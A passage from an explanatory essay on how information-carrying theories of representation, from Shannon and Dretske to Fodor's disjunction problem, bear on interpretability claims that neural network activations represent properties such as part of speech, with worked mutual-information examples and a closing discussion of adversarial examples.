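# Information-carrying theories of representation applied to neural network activations

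## What is asked when an activation is said to represent something

Information-carrying theories of representation are views in the philosophy of mind about what makes an internal state, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, stand for something else. They start from the idea that the state depends lawfully or statistically on what it stands for, as the number of rings in a tree stump depends on the tree's age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current debate to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe and to Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), which took its notion of information from the mathematical theory of communication. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs, now make a similar assumption about artificial systems. They train a small classifier to predict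 a property of the input from a network's activations, and when the classifier succeeds, they often say that the network represents the property.

A typical claim is that a layer of a language model represents a word's part of speech, because a classifier can tell nouns from verbs using only that layer's activations. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained such classifiers at nine depths of Llama-3-8B. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained similar classifiers to detect inflection, such as whether a word is plural or in the past tense, in 25 language models, 19 of which they tested on English. Their simplest classifiers scored about 0.9 to 1.0 on English inflection at every depth.

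Such claims matter because people use them to explain what models do. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives an invented example. BERT, an early language model from Google, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This may well be false, but to find out, we need to know what it means for BERT to represent parts of speech and what it means for BERT to misrepresent one. A classifier's accuracy alone does not answer either question.

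### Activations, probes, vehicles and contents

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a layer (or part of a layer) produces for a given input. Language models work on words or pieces of words, each with its own vector at every layer. Li and Subramani ran whole sentences through each model and recorded the vector at the position of the word they were studying. If the model had split that word into pieces, they used the vector for the last piece.

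A probe is a classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from these activations while the network stays frozen. They fit the probe to many activations paired with the correct labels, then test it on inputs not used in training. A linear probe scores each possible label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and picks the label with the highest score. If it does well on the new inputs, the property is linearly decodable. Some of a probe's accuracy may come from memorising its training labels, so careful studies also train a probe on random labels for comparison.

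Harding treats the network as two parts, divided at the layer in question. The first part turns the sentence into an activation, and the second turns the activation into an output. The researcher attaches a probe at the division, where it receives the same activation as the later layers. The probe's success does not show how those layers use the activation.

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from one well-known paper, which says in one place that weights connect features and in another that a network recognises "dog related features,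 including heads". Features in the first sense are vehicles, because weights connect parts of a network, while features in the second sense are contents, because a dog's head is in the world or in the picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distinction separates the question of what a model represents from the question of which parts of it do the representing.

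In the part-of-speech claim, the content is the property of being a noun, a verb or an adjective. Harding argues that the natural vehicle is the whole pattern of activations rather than the vector for the single word "waltzes". This pattern is the set of vectors that the layer takes on across all the inputs of a task. The reason, discussed below, concerns how information works.

The word "representation" also has two uses. In machine learning, any intermediate activation counts as a representation of the input, however the network goes on to use it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) considers this engineering use well motivated and productive. In cognitive science, a representation is supposed to explain behaviour: it is an internal stand-in for something, and the system performs its task partly because it has the stand-in. Harding's test for this sense is that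 it supports statements such as "if the system had not represented this property, it would have failed the task". *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) objects that the engineering use is too broad to pick out a useful kind of thing, and cites William Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

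The two uses cause problems only when someone moves from one to the other without argument. Landau and Keren find such a move in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which starts from a measured similarity in how different large models arrange their inputs and concludes that the models are converging on the structure of reality. The researcher who explains BERT's mistake also needs the explanatory sense, but usually has only a probing result as evidence.

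### Entropy and mutual information

A successful probe shows most directly that the activations carry information about the property. A state carries information about something when it depends on that thing statistically or lawfully, so that learning the state reduces uncertainty about the thing. The standard way to measure this comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon set meaning aside at the outset, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". What matters to the engineer is that the sender selected the message from a set of possible messages, and the system has to work for all of them.

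The entropy of a variable Z measures how uncertain its value is on average:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over the possible values, and the unit is the bit. If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, its part of speech has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains about Z after one learns the activation h. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

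I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but a simple example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer's activations fall into only two regions, A and B, and the inputs contain as many nouns as verbs. Each cell gives the share of all inputs with that combination of region and part of speech.

| | Region A | Region B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Verb | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
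| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Before seeing the activation, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the word is a noun or a verb. If the activation lies in region A, the word is a noun with probability 0.8 and a verb with probability 0.2, so the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits. In region B the probabilities are reversed and the entropy is the same. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. A probe that answers "noun" for A and "verb" for B would be right 80 per cent of the time, although the activation removes only a little over a quarter of the uncertainty.

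A probe's expected loss sets a lower bound on mutual information. Researchers usually train probes to minimise cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the probe puts less probability on the correct label. As Harding notes, the expected loss cannot fall below H(Z|h). In the toy case, a probe with an expected loss of 0.8 bits would prove that the mutual information is at least 0.2 bits. A good probe therefore shows that information is present, but a bad one doesn't show that it is absent, since a better probe might exist.

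All these quantities are defined over a distribution of inputs, so a claim that a layer carries a certain number of bits about part of speech is incomplete unless it specifies that distribution. Suppose the toy network stays the same, with 80 per cent of nouns still landing in A and 80 per cent of verbs in B, but the input text has nine nouns for every verb. The entropy of the part of speech drops to 0.47 bits and the mutual information to about 0.10 bits. If the text contains only nouns, both are zero.

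A single activation vector has no mutual information by itself. If h can take only one value, learning that value rules nothing out, and I(Z;h) is zero. People say that a particular vector "carries the information that the word is a noun", and this is partly right, because an activation in region A raises the probability of a noun from 0.5 to 0.8. But both probabilities come from the whole table. This is why Harding treats the pattern of activations as the vehicle. That leaves a gap, because the explanation of BERT's mistake was about one vector, for one word in one sentence.

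Mutual information is also symmetric. As Yetman points out, if an activation carries information about a word's part of speech, then the part of speech carries exactly as much information about the activation. But we would not say that the part of speech represents the activation.

### Meaning that can be false

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes natural meaning, as when smoke means fire, from non-natural meaning, as when a sentence means that there is a fire. It gives the classic tests for telling them apart. Spots on a patient mean measles only if the patient has measles, but three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and it is not. What the rings mean can also be put in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), and somebody meant it, or should have. Neither is true of the spots, so their meaning is natural and that of the rings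 is non-natural.

Thoughts, like the bell, can be false. A person who sees a fox in bad light may think it is a dog, and a theory of what thoughts are about has to allow for such errors. A theory of what BERT's activations represent has to allow for them too, if BERT really did represent "waltzes" as a verb.

Grice explained non-natural meaning by the intentions of a speaker, who wants an audience to believe something partly because the audience recognises that intention. This explanation does not apply to activations, because nobody utters them. A researcher could decide that region A means "noun", but that meaning would come from the researcher, just as the meaning of a percentage sign comes from the people who use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theories aim to explain meaning that does not come from people in this way, using only physical conditions, while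 still allowing that a representation can be false.

Mutual information is looser than natural meaning in that it tolerates exceptions, whereas Dretske's definition requires the signal to make the fact certain. But it is no better at accounting for error. In the table, a fifth of the words in region A are verbs. We could say that region A means "noun" and is wrong a fifth of the time, or that it collects mostly nouns and some verbs and is never wrong. The numbers are consistent with both descriptions. Swapping the two columns, so that most nouns land in B and most verbs in A, also leaves the mutual information at 0.28 bits.

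*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The wearer reaches to the left for an object on the right, and we would naturally say that the visual system has misrepresented the object's location. Yet the wearer's internal states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so they carry the same amount of information about it.

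### Information, usefulness, format and use

Representation may require more than carrying information. Baker and colleagues, from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, compared how the three fields use the word "representation" and distinguished four aspects of an internal state.

- **Carrying information.** The state depends statistically on some feature of the world.
- **Useful information.** The feature matters to the system's goals. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the layout of the maze matters and the texture of the walls generally does not, unless the rat might climb out.
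- **Usable format.** The information has a form that a later stage of processing could read. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but it takes a great deal of further processing to extract it. Researchers commonly treat linear decodability as the mark of a usable format.
- **Actual use.** The state has a causal effect on what the system does next. Information can be relevant, easy to read and still idle.

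They then sort existing ideas of representation into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. Level 2 also requires the information to be useful, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. Training a linear probe is one of their standard examples of Level 2 work. It assumes that the property matters to the system and that later stages can read what a linear probe can read.

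High accuracy from a linear probe supports the part-of-speech claim at Level 2, given those assumptions, but Level 3 requires other evidence. Li and Subramani did intervene on activations, for example by adding a vector that should turn a past-tense form into an "-ing" form. However, they measured success with their own probe, so the experiment shows that the probe's classification changes but doesn't show whether the model's output would.

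Iyer and Shani's results give a further reason for caution, because they suggest that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the model performs. They replaced some of the nouns, verbs, adjectives, or all three in a text with synonyms or broader terms, then trained Llama-3-8B further on the result. Replacing all three raised the accuracy of part-of-speech probes most, compared with models trained on repeats of the original sentences. Replacing only verbs gave the most consistent improvement on seven other language tasks, without an unusually large rise in probe accuracy. The differences in probe accuracy were under half a percentage point, so this is weak evidence, and it does not show that the model does not use parts of speech.

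Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels. Someone who wants to compare two networks, or to build a tool that reads a network's activations, may need only Level 1 or Level 2. Explaining BERT's mistake requires more than the engineering sense of "represent", and the central question is how much more. Does an activation represent a property if the two share mutual information, or if a linear probe can recover the property from the activation?

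If mutual information is enough for representation, representation is nearly everywhere. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about which ink the printing factory had in stock. If linear decodability is enough, what a network represents depends on the researcher's choice of decoder. Harding's three criteria and Yetman's four conditions both require that a representation carry information and that the system use that information.

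## Dretske's theory of information and content

Mutual information is a property of a whole pattern of activations, whereas Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* gives a theory of the information in a single signal, such as the vector for "waltzes". Dretske (1983) summarises the book in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He first explains what it is for a signal to carry a particular piece of information, then how a state inside a person or an animal comes to have a content that can be true or false. On his view, information existed before there was anyone to interpret it.

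### From average amounts to particular contents

Dretske took from Shannon the idea of a channel, which is a dependence between conditions at a source and conditions at a receiver. The throw of a fair die generates about 2.6 bits, because one of six equally likely outcomes occurs. The number of those bits that reach a receiver depends on how closely the receiver's state follows the die. But Shannon's theory is about averages over everything a channel might transmit, and Dretske wanted to know what a single signal conveys. One can average the number of bits in the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married, but not the content of the two messages.

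His definition therefore concerns one signal and one fact. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is an item at the source, F is a property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities there. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is no chance that the tank is empty. The second condition excludes facts that were certain before the signal arrived. The information a signal carries can also depend on k. If a chess player knows that a knight must be on one of two squares, the news that it is not on the first carries the information that it is on the second, while someone without that knowledge learns only that it is not on the first.

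The dependence also has to be lawful. Two rooms may both be at 72°F, but a thermometer in one carries information only about that room, because its reading depends only on the temperature there. The link between a trained network's input and its activations is lawful in this sense, and anyone with a copy of the network can easily examine it by changing a word in the input and calculating what the activation would have been.

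High mutual information is neither necessary nor sufficient for an activation to carry a particular piece of information. The toy layer described earlier has 0.28 bits of mutual information with part of speech, yet an activation in region A does not carry the information that the word is a noun, because some of the words there are verbs. Suppose instead that one per cent of words land in a region C, that the network's workings guarantee that only nouns land there, and that the remaining nouns and verbs share another region in nearly equal numbers. The mutual information is then only about 0.01 bits, but an activation in C does carry the information that the word is a noun.

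Critics have concluded that Shannon's theory contributes little to Dretske's. Dretske held that a signal carrying some fact must carry at least as many bits as the fact generates. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* calls this link to amounts of information "highly doubtful". Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, goes further and restates Dretske's account of content in propositional logic, without amounts of information. The toy layer supports these critics, because a figure in bits does not determine whether any single activation carries a given content.

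### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gave three arguments for the strict requirement that the probability be 1. Suppose that 0.9 were enough. A signal that made it 0.91 probable that a word is a noun and 0.91 probable that it is plural would then carry both pieces of information. But if the two properties are independent given the signal, the probability that the word is a plural noun is 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that it is both.

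Any lower threshold also seems arbitrary. If I draw a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, I do not know that it is red before I look. Chater shows that raising the threshold does not help, because for any threshold below 1, there is a lottery large enough that buying a losing ticket carries the information that it will lose. The buyer would then learn nothing by scratching off the foil. Sebastián and Artiga add in *Information and Metacognition* that representations in nature vary so widely that any single threshold would probably exclude some real ones and admit some states that represent nothing.

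The argument most relevant to neural networks rests on what Dretske called the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, a perfect photocopy of a perfect photocopy preserves the original text. Dretske argued that without this principle, information could not flow through a series of stages.

Any threshold below 1 violates the principle. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, and a chain has ten independent links that each pass on the message correctly with probability 0.95. Each stage then carries information about the stage before it, but all ten links are correct only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the time. If the message is either "noun" or "verb", and the two are equally common, two errors can cancel out, so the end of the chain matches the start about 67 per cent of the time. That is still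 far below the threshold, so the end does not carry information about the start, even though every link met the threshold.

Large language models have dozens of layers. Suppose a researcher shows that a region of each layer's activations indicates, with 95 per cent reliability, a corresponding region in the layer before. It does not follow that the last layer indicates anything about the input with 95 per cent reliability. If errors are independent, a chain of thirty such links runs without a fault 21 per cent of the time, and its end matches its start 52 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The errors in a real network may not be independent, and the result could be better or worse than these figures, so the researcher has to compare the last layer with the input directly. The xerox principle would make that comparison unnecessary only if every link were certain.

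Dretske's definition requires the earlier condition to be certain given the later one. A network computes each layer exactly from the one before, but this only makes the later activation certain given the earlier one. Dretske's requirement fails whenever words from different regions at one layer land in the same region at the next.

In *Probability and information*, Suppes accepted that transitivity fails and saw nothing wrong with it. He replied that information decays as it passes from one source to another, and that people expect this and allow for it. Mutual information measures the decay. In the noun-or-verb chain, it falls from 0.71 bits after one link to about 0.09 bits after ten. Dretske's argument therefore shows only that if carrying a particular content is all or nothing and survives any number of stages, it requires certainty. Someone who lets information come in degrees can give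 up the xerox principle instead of requiring certainty.

### Channel conditions

Requiring certainty may seem to imply that no signal ever carries information, since a voltmeter's spring could break or a prankster could tamper with its leads. Dretske replied that we measure information against background conditions that we treat as fixed, which he called channel conditions, and that changes in these conditions do not count among the possibilities. In the same way, we call a refrigerator empty although it contains air and dust, because we are not counting those. He admitted that there is a "certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what is stable enough to count as a channel condition.

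For an activation, the channel conditions would include the network's weights and correctly working hardware. Whether they include the kind of text that the network receives is less clear. Chater gives the example of a male butterfly whose detector fires at any nearby pair of red spots. Where only female butterflies have such spots, the detector's firing carries the information that a female is near. The firing no longer carries this information if a passing explorer's watch with a red display counts as a possibility. Chater concludes that a signal carries information only relative to a chosen description of the situation. Likewise, a region of a layer's activations might contain only activations for nouns when the input is edited news text, but also some for verbs when the input is poetry. Whether an activation in this region carries the information "noun" therefore depends on the choice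 of inputs, as mutual information does.

Testing alone cannot establish a probability of 1 either. A probe that makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen words could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Certainty would require an argument based on how the network computes its activations.

### Nested information and semantic content

A signal that carries one piece of information also carries others. For example, a signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. Dretske called the less specific information nested in the more specific. Laws of nature also produce nesting. Since water always contains oxygen, a signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. Nesting does not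 result from accidental regularities, so if every sphere in a room happens to be plastic, a state can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic.

Beliefs are more selective than this, since a child can believe that a glass contains water without believing anything about oxygen. So Dretske could not count all the information a state carries as what it represents, and he looked for the most specific piece. In his terms, a signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no other information about s except what is nested in s's being F. If it carries more specific information about s, it carries the information that s is F in analogue form. This differs from the usual contrast between discrete and continuous signals. The spoken sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form. A photograph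 of the cup carries it in analogue form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and the cup's size and colour.

In the chapter *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) illustrates the step from analogue to digital with a simple machine. A speedometer registers one of 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, and so carries about 6.6 bits. It feeds a converter that sounds one of four tones, for the ranges 0–14, 15–24, 25–49 and 50–99. At 43 mph the third tone sounds, which carries 2 bits because it narrows 100 possible speeds to 25. The tone carries the information that the speed is between 25 and 49 in digital form. The speedometer carries the same information in analogue form, as part of the more specific information that the speed is 43 mph. The converter loses the exact speed, and so puts 43 mph and 32 mph in the same class. Dretske held that all recognition and classification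 involve such a loss of information.

Dretske set a stricter condition for semantic content, his term for the kind of content that a belief has. A state's semantic content is a piece of information it carries that is not nested in any other information it carries, about anything. Chater found that this wording prevents any fact about the source from being a signal's content, because everything the signal carries is nested in the fact that the signal is in a certain state. Chater's repair lets facts that imply each other count as contents together.

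Even with that repair, the theory makes it hard to infer semantic content from a probe's results. For common language models, there are proofs that an activation can determine the whole text up to that point. Such an activation carries "noun" in analogue form, as the photograph carries the information about coffee, so "noun" is not its semantic content. A probe that outputs only "noun" or "verb" resembles the converter with its four tones. If it never made a mistake, its output would carry the part of speech in digital form. But the researcher built the probe, so attributing the content to the network would require finding a state of the network itself that is the same for all nouns, however else they differ.

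### One activation, its input and the world

The information a single activation carries about the input depends first on how we describe the activation. Many different words may produce an activation somewhere in region A, but far fewer can produce one exact vector. Before a language model mixes in any context, each item in its vocabulary normally has its own vector, which identifies the item with certainty. The item's spelling is nested in that information, but its part of speech may not be, since "dances" can be a noun or a verb. If a vector at a deeper layer identifies the whole sentence, it also carries each word's part of speech, as long as English grammar allows only one for that word in that sentence.

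An activation can carry information about the input text without carrying information about the world the text describes. If the input is "It is raining in Oslo", the activation can make it certain that the text contains the word "raining", but not that it is raining, because people also write this sentence in novels or by mistake, and the same text produces the same activation each time. One could treat the truth of the text as a channel condition, as a reader does with a trusted weather report, but language models receive all kinds of text, and much of it is false or invented.

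Dretske's later essay *Epistemology & Information* discusses a similar case. A computer can store "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy" and retrieve both in the same way, and many people in the information sciences would call both information. Dretske objected that this ignores the difference between information, which has to be true, and meaning, which does not. A language model may process the two sentences quite differently, but no activation carries the information that Paris is the capital of Italy.

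Dretske's account of hearing suggests a further reason to think that activations primarily represent the text rather than the world it describes. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the listener's experience carries information about both the bell and the button, yet we say that the listener hears the bell. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a blog post about the book, quotes Dretske's explanation that if faulty wiring makes the bell ring when nobody is at the door, the experience still carries information about the bell but no longer about the button. He therefore said that the experience gives the bell primary representation and the button only secondary representation. Similarly, if people start writing "It is raining in Oslo" whatever the weather, an activation still carries information about the sentence but not about the weather.

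The same reasoning could be extended from the bell to the listener's eardrum. Dretske answered that perception stays much the same while the patterns reaching the senses vary, so it carries information about the more distant object. In the comments on the post, Dan Ryder objects that a long list of alternative eardrum patterns would fit the experience just as reliably as the bell does.

### Certainty and error

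According to Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, two objections led most philosophers to give up purely informational theories of this kind. One is that, in nature, one state hardly ever makes another certain, even when the background conditions are fixed. A reviewer of Dretske's book had illustrated the definition with a Geiger counter whose click makes it certain that an alpha ray was emitted. Real counters give some false alarms and miss some particles, but Suppes argued that it would be absurd to say that experiments with them convey no information. Channel conditions do not remove the difficulty, because many measurement errors have no identifiable cause that one could treat as fixed.

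An activation partly avoids this objection because it can determine some properties of the input exactly. But most probing results concern regions of activation space, and the region that a probe labels "noun" carries the information that a word is a noun only if the probe makes no errors there. Later informational theories drop the requirement of certainty and compare probabilities instead.

The other objection is that error becomes impossible. If a state carries the information that s is F, then s is F. Dretske accepted this for information, saying that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. But people have false beliefs and act on them. In one of Chater's examples, someone mistakes the pen on his desk for a pencil and goes next door to borrow a pen. To explain why he went, we need a state with false content.

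The suggestion that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb also needs an account of misrepresentation. On Dretske's definition, no activation can carry the information that "waltzes" is a verb in that sentence, because it is a noun there. If the exact vector determines the input sentence, it even carries the information that the word is a noun, however BERT uses the vector afterwards.

Dretske knew that carrying information was not enough for belief. A patch of blue ink on a map means water even where the map-maker put it in the wrong place, because blue ink has the role of carrying that information. He proposed that brain states acquire such a role during a period of learning, and he developed this idea further in 1988. A child who has learned the concept of a bird and then says "bird" on seeing an aeroplane would be misrepresenting the aeroplane. But this is true only if the child's state acquired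 the role of carrying the information "bird" and not "bird or aeroplane", since with the broader role the child would have made no mistake.

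## The disjunction problem and error in a network's states

Dretske's theory, like any theory that derives a state's content from its causes or correlates, needs a reason to say that the child's state means "bird" and not "bird or aeroplane". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the unwanted content joins the right cause to a wrong one with "or". Its best-known form is in Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984).

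### Fodor's argument

On the simplest causal theory, a state means whatever reliably causes it. Robert Cummins's chapter *Covariance II* illustrates the objection to this theory with a cat called Graycat. Suppose Graycat triggers the state in a person's mind that means "dog". We want to conclude that the person has mistaken a cat for a dog. But because a cat is now among the state's causes, the theory implies that the state means "dog or cat", or perhaps "dog or Graycat". Graycat fits either description, so the person has made no mistake. On this theory, any evidence that a state misrepresents something is better evidence that we have misdescribed its content.

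Cummins argues that we cannot dismiss Graycat as a fluke by counting only reliable causes, because we can make the cause reliable by describing the situation in enough detail. The same cat in the same light would presumably trigger the state again. Some mistakes are also systematic. A person who cannot tell shrews from mice may take every shrew for a mouse, and even this would not be an error under the theory.

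Another reply is that only causes under normal conditions determine a state's content. In good light and at a sensible distance, people do not confuse foxes with dogs, so the content does not include foxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections that Fodor made to this in 1984. First, if only dogs trigger the state in good light, it could mean either "dog" or "dog in good light". Second, even if it means "dog" in good light, we still need a reason to think it means the same in bad light, where foxes trigger it too. Fodor later proposed that foxes trigger the state only because dogs do, and not the other way round, an idea discussed below.

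Some unwanted causes involve no error. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may make someone think of dogs without mistaking anything for a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* therefore warn that it may be too quick to treat the disjunction problem and the possibility of false belief as one problem. Manfredi and Summerfield's *Robustness without asymmetry* (1992) also discusses this wider problem, which includes explaining how a state keeps its meaning when many different things trigger it. Similarly, a riddle whose answer is "horse" might produce the same activation in a language model as the word itself, and a researcher can produce that activation directly by adding a vector to a layer.

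### A unit that fires for horses and for cows at night

Measuring information in bits does not remove the disjunction problem. Suppose a unit in an image classifier, meaning one of the numbers in an activation, counts as firing when it passes a threshold. The classifier receives images in the following proportions.

| Image | Share of all images | Share that makes the unit fire | Firings, as a share of all images |
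|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.1900 |
| Cow at night | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0400 |
| Anything else | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.0075 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.2375 |

The function h(p) gives the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability p. Before we know anything about the image, our uncertainty about whether the unit fires is h(0.2375) = 0.791 bits. Since mutual information is symmetric, we can calculate the information that the firing carries about a given property by subtracting, from 0.791 bits, the uncertainty about the firing that remains once we know whether the image has that property.

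Take "horse" first. The unit fires for 0.95 of the horses and for (0.0400 + 0.0075) / 0.80 = 0.0594 of the other images, so

I(horse; unit) = 0.791 − [0.20 × h(0.95) + 0.80 × h(0.0594)]
= 0.791 − [0.20 × 0.286 + 0.80 × 0.325]
= 0.47 bits

For "horse or cow at night", the unit fires for (0.1900 + 0.0400) / 0.25 = 0.92 of the images with the property and for 0.01 of the rest:

I(horse or cow at night; unit) = 0.791 − [0.25 × h(0.92) + 0.75 × h(0.01)]
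= 0.791 − [0.25 × 0.402 + 0.75 × 0.081]
= 0.63 bits

A rule that maximises information picks the disjunction "horse or cow at night" over "horse" as the unit's content. If the unit means "horse", a fifth of its firings are false alarms, mostly caused by cows. The disjunction makes the cow firings correct, so only about 3 per cent of all firings are false.

The same rule can also remove the remaining errors. The classifier computes the unit's value from the image, so a definite set of images makes the unit fire. The unit carries 0.79 bits about whether an image belongs to that set, which is the most it can carry about anything. If membership in that set is the unit's content, the unit never misrepresents an image.

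If "horse" and "horse or cow at night" are the only contents allowed, the rule leaves room for occasional mistakes. If the unit's firing rate for cows at night fell below about 37 per cent and everything else stayed the same, "horse" would carry more information than the disjunction. The rule would therefore count an occasional confusion as an error and a dependable one as a correct detection. This is hard to accept, because a person who takes every shrew for a mouse is more confused than one who does so now and then.

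### Mistaken units and polysemantic units

Interpretability researchers face the disjunction problem in practice when they find a unit that looks polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. The unit in the table might be a horse detector that makes mistakes in the dark, or the network might use it for both horses and cows at night and rely on other units to tell them apart. The firing rates fit both explanations, and more images of the same kinds would only make the rates more precise.

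The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is a dialogue about this problem between John and Steve. Steve describes a neuron that fires for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also for pictures of an impersonator. John imagines a network that removes noise from images and turns a dark picture of a cow into a clean picture of a horse. He says current interpretability methods mostly look for an activation vector that lights up if and only if horses are involved. The network's actual horse vector would fail this test because it also lights up for some cows, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it was polysemantic. Steve prefers to ask what the vector is for, just as a heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to do so. A later section discusses this solution.

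A commenter on the post replies that error shows up as bad predictions downstream. Suppose a person sees a cow at night and their "horse" neurons fire. If they expect an even chance of brown fur or black-and-white spots when somebody shines a torch on the animal, "horse or cow at night" describes the neurons well. If they confidently expect a horse and the torch shows a cow, they were wrong.

This proposal suits networks because researchers can trace how a unit affects later layers. In John's example, the cleaned-up picture has a horse's head and mane, which a photograph taken in daylight would contradict. But the proposal requires evidence about the unit's effects as well as its correlation with the input. Researchers can get this evidence by intervening on the activation, as Harding proposes. The later states also need contents of their own. If a later unit stands for "mane", someone could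 redescribe it as "mane, or cow's neck in the dark", and the problem would return. The redescription has to stop at an output that we can compare with the world, such as a picture or a sentence. A classifier whose only output is the label "horse" makes no further prediction to check.

Other comments on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* complicate the choice between error and polysemanticity:

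- The fault may lie in the measuring tool. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to break activations into simpler components. If a component that seems to detect cats also responds to raccoons, the network's own cat detector may be sound and the autoencoder may have distorted it.
- Later layers may correct the unit. A cat detector that fires for some raccoons does not show that the whole network confuses the two.
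- There may be no single horse detector. One commenter points out that a network could recognise objects perfectly with units for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", given enough of them in the right arrangement.

Another commenter doubts that the distinction matters for safety, since a researcher who knows everything that triggers a unit, and what the unit then does, can predict the network's behaviour whether or not the unit's activation is an error. This is a fair point about prediction, but an explanation like the one suggested for BERT's mistake about "waltzes" still depends on there being a misrepresentation.

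### Tasks, formats and flipped images

Baker and colleagues describe two assumptions that would allow a state to be wrong. Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose the region responds to such objects exactly as it does to real faces (the study that Baker and colleagues draw on did find differences). If information alone determines what the region represents, then it represents "face or face-like object", and it is right about the outlet.

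One way to allow for error is to say what task the region serves. If its task is to help people identify other humans, it fails when it responds to an outlet as if it were a face, and we can call that state a misrepresentation. Likewise, if the classifier's task is to find horses, the horse unit misrepresents a cow at night when it fires in response to one. But if the unit were part of a camera that warns drivers of large animals on the road, firing at a cow would be a success. This approach therefore needs some fact about the system that determines its task.

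The other way to allow for misrepresentation is to assume a limited decoder. Faces and face-like objects, such as electrical outlets, might produce different patterns of activity that a linear decoder can't fully separate. The best linear decoder would then classify some outlets as faces, and we could count those cases as misrepresentations. For a layer of a network, this makes error depend on which decoder we choose. It is also unclear whether the activation or the decoder is at fault, since the activation may contain all the information needed to tell faces from outlets.

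The wearer of the prism glasses described earlier makes errors without confusing one kind of object with another. A network that locates objects would do the same if we mirrored every input image. If mirrored scenes are as common as the originals, the activations carry exactly as many bits about each object's position as before, but the network now marks the object on the wrong side. We cannot explain this mistake away by giving the activations a disjunctive content, and we can detect it only by comparing the network's output with the scene.

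### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network give the wrong answer. In the best-known kind, an ordinary input is changed too slightly for people to notice. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after such a change. Several researchers have argued that the network may be detecting something real, even though this looks like a clear case of misrepresentation.

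Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature so that its average is zero. A feature f is useful if it correlates with the label across ordinary images x:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

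It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[worst case over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. It helps predict the label in ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse it with a change people do not see.

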